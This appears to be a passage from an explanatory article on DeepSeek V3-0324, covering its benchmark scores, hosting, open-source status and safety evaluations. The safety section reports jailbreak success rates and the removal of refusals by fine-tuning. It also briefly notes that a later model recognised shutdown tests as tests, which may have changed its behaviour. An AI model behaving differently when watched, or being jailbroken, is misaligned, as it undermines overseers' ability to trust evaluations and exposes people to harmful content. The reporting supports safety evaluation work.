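Paul Gauthier, who develops the programming tool Aider, published one of the first independent scores. His polyglot test uses 225 of the hardest exercises from Exercism, a website for learning to program, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. A model that fails an exercise sees the results of the automatic checks and gets a second attempt, as Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* explains. The test covers editing files and correcting mistakes as well as writing code.

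V3-0324 scored 55 percent, solving about 124 exercises. That was about 15 more than a preview of the original V3, which scored 48.4 percent in December, according to Willison. Gauthier's result is consistent with the 55.1 percent that DeepSeek later reported in its V3.1 model card.

Gauthier ranked V3-0324 second among non-reasoning models, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some reasoning models scored higher. A month earlier, Willison's *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet* (2025) had listed that model at 64.9 percent with up to 32,000 thinking tokens, just ahead of a combination of R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models released later in 2025 passed all of these scores. DeepSeek's own V3.2-Exp reached 74.2 percent in reasoning mode, according to Steel.dev, and LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot Leaderboard* lists GPT-5 at 88.0 percent.

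Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave V3-0324 a score of 53 on an index that combines seven tests. In a statement that the news site LatestLY reprinted, the company called V3-0324 the highest-scoring non-reasoning model and said no open-weight model had led that group before. LatestLY reported the same score for Grok 3, so V3-0324 at best tied for the lead.

The index has changed since then, because Artificial Analysis replaces tests that the leading models have mastered with harder ones. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put V3-0324 at 22 points, about 13 below Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, the best proprietary model of V3-0324's time. By April 2026, the best open-weight models scored 54 and GPT-5.5 scored 60. Artificial Analysis's page for V3-0324 uses another version of the index and shows 10 points, below the median of 12 for similar models. The weights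 are the same in all three cases, so scores are comparable only within the same version of the index.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) provides the most direct check on DeepSeek's claims, with results for all four tests in the model card. The last three columns below show the lab's results in percent. Claude's are without thinking.

| Test | DeepSeek's score for V3-0324 | V3-0324 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
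|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | 83.3 | 80.7 | 65.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.4 | 69.7 | 67.7 | 50.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 59.4 | 53.3 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 49.2 | 79.8 | 63.2 | 51.0 |
| GAIA | Not given | 20.0 | 56.4 | 34.6 |

The first three rows broadly support DeepSeek. The AIME figures differ by about two problems out of 30, which could easily be luck. The 30-point gap on LiveCodeBench is too large to be luck and most likely means the lab used an easier set of problems. On that benchmark, V3-0324's lead over the other two models is more informative than its score. The lab took results from an existing leaderboard where it could, so not every number is a new measurement.

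GAIA is a set of 165 questions that a model can answer only by browsing the web, reading files or running code, usually in several steps. The lab counted a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. V3-0324 did much worse than both rivals on GAIA. DeepSeek had advertised better function calling without publishing a score, but the model remained weak at longer tasks with tools.

The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from the BAAI FlagEval Team in Beijing, tested models on newly collected questions to reduce the chance that the models had seen the answers in training, and ran each question four times. V3-0324 solved 14.0 percent of a small set of recent LeetCode programming problems and none of the hard ones. GPT-4.1 solved 15.0 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking turned off, solved 18.4 percent.

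The team also wrote 39 factual questions on niche subjects. V3-0324 got 75.0 percent right, the same as GPT-4.1, but it declined to answer only 2.6 percent, so nearly all its misses were wrong answers rather than refusals.

### Hosting and use

On the day of the upload, V3-0324 was available on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Willison could use it with only one of his two OpenRouter accounts. He suspected that the other failed because he had told OpenRouter not to use models that train on his data.

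GitHub retired the original V3 on 11 April, as announced, and told users to switch to V3-0324. Microsoft sells access to V3-0324 directly through Azure and last updated its catalogue entry in December 2025, four months after DeepSeek dropped the model from its own API. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V3 0324 Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* now marks the model as deprecated and lists one remaining API provider.

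It is hard to say how much the licence contributed to this. GitHub had hosted the original V3 under the old terms, so the restrictions had not deterred a large American company. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. That figure covers all DeepSeek models, and R1 made DeepSeek famous in January.

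### Is it open source?

Most reports called V3-0324 open source, a label many had already given the original V3. SiliconANGLE described V3's original licence, which forbade eleven uses, as "a custom open-source license". The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that approves open-source licences, would disagree, because its rules do not allow a licence to exclude a field of use such as military work. The OSI has approved the MIT License, so the change in March removed this objection.

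A second objection concerns the OSI's separate definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024. It requires a developer to provide the weights, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. An MIT licence gives people rights over whatever the developer publishes, but it doesn't oblige the developer to publish anything more. A participant in the OSI forum thread *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?* made this point about R1, which has the same licence as V3-0324.

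DeepSeek has published code for running V3, but not the full code for training it or a detailed account of the data. Stanford CRFM gave the company no points on disclosure of how it acquired its data. The statements available to CRFM mention "plain web pages and e-books" and licensed datasets from third parties, a description far too general for anyone to assemble an equivalent dataset.

People who use "open source" more loosely have a reasonable practical case. Someone who wants to adapt a model needs the weights and some data of their own, and hardly anyone could afford to repeat V3's training run even with the code and data. But outsiders need the missing information to check the model, for example to find out whether the training text included their own work. The term "open-weight" avoids this argument. Artificial Analysis used both terms in its March statement, calling the success of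 an open-weight model "a milestone for open source".

### Safety tests

Researchers had found weaknesses in the original V3 before the update. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) gives an example of a bad answer in which V3 suggested offering bribes to get access to government officials. Another "misjudgment" concerned sovereignty over a disputed reef, so the test partly measured agreement with China's official position. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's language models handled direct harmful requests well, but that users could easily jailbreak them by using cleverly worded prompts to get round their refusals. The models also produced harmful content more readily in English than in Chinese.

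These results may not apply to V3-0324, because DeepSeek changed its post-training, which is where a model mostly learns to refuse. The FlagEval team does list V3-0324 by name in its safety test. The researchers had language models draft harmful requests, then checked and edited them by hand until they had 20 in each of six categories. They also made 96 jailbreak prompts. They scored the answers using the method from StrongREJECT, an earlier benchmark, in which a language model judges whether an answer is a refusal and, if not, how specific and convincing it is.

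| Model | Open-weight | Success on 120 harmful requests (%) | Success on 96 jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Yes | 30.8 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Yes | 30.0 | 39.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no thinking | Yes | 28.3 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | No | 18.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no thinking | No | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | Yes | 1.7 | 0.0 |

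Higher scores are worse, and V3-0324 had the third-highest on both sets among all the models tested. The success rate was 75 percent for requests about cybercrime, 45 percent for chemical and biological weapons and drugs, 5 percent for harassment and zero for other illegal activity. These figures are rough because each category had only 20 requests, so a single request changes the rate by five percentage points. The overall jailbreak result, 64 successes out of 96, is more reliable, and the gap to GPT-4.1 is far too large to be chance.

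OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B was among the safest models in the test, so open weights alone do not explain the result. The team did not include the original V3, so the results cannot show whether the March update made the model safer or less safe.

Shanghai AI Lab mainly tested whether models are capable of causing severe harm. It set "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as thresholds for intolerable risk in areas such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication. In its July 2025 findings, none of the 18 models, including V3-0324, crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. The lab could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. These findings are compatible with the FlagEval team's, because a model may readily answer a request about hacking without being good enough at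 hacking to carry out a serious attack.

### Why a hosted model can look safer

Both groups tested V3-0324 through online services rather than on their own machines. The operator of such a service may add a system prompt, block some requests before they reach the model, check answers before the user sees them and ban accounts that repeatedly request harmful content, so test results can reflect these measures as well as the model's weights.

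Microsoft wrote in the catalogue warning mentioned earlier that it and outside researchers had found V3 "less aligned than other models", with lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. Azure runs both prompts and answers through Microsoft's content filter by default, so tests of V3-0324 there measure the model and filter together unless the filter is turned off.

The problem affects the FlagEval results in particular. DeepSeek replaced V3-0324 with V3.1 in its API during the work, so the team used both DeepSeek's service and other providers for the DeepSeek models. V3.1's much lower jailbreak score may come from better training, but could also come partly from filters on whichever service the team used.

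DeepSeek acknowledged in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that jailbreaks are a worse problem for open models because copies that people run themselves lack a "risk control system", and it advised developers to add one. In the paper's tests, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 17.6 to 36.4 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and from 25.2 to 85.9 percent for R1.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) measured the effect of filters directly, though on a much later model. DeepSeek commissioned the study but had no say in the tests or findings. Concordia AI ran the model with and without additional guardrails and attacked it with jailbreaks that adapted to its answers. The attacks lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain on biological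 risks.

The result on shutdown scripts mentioned earlier, from the same study, is less certain because Concordia AI found that the model often recognised that kind of test as a test, which may have changed its behaviour. These numbers can't be applied directly to V3-0324, which had different training and possibly different filters on DeepSeek's servers. But they make it likely that tests of V3-0324 through a filtered service understate the risk from a downloaded copy. People with the weights can also fine-tune V3-0324 to stop refusing, and neither the FlagEval team nor Shanghai AI Lab tested such a copy.
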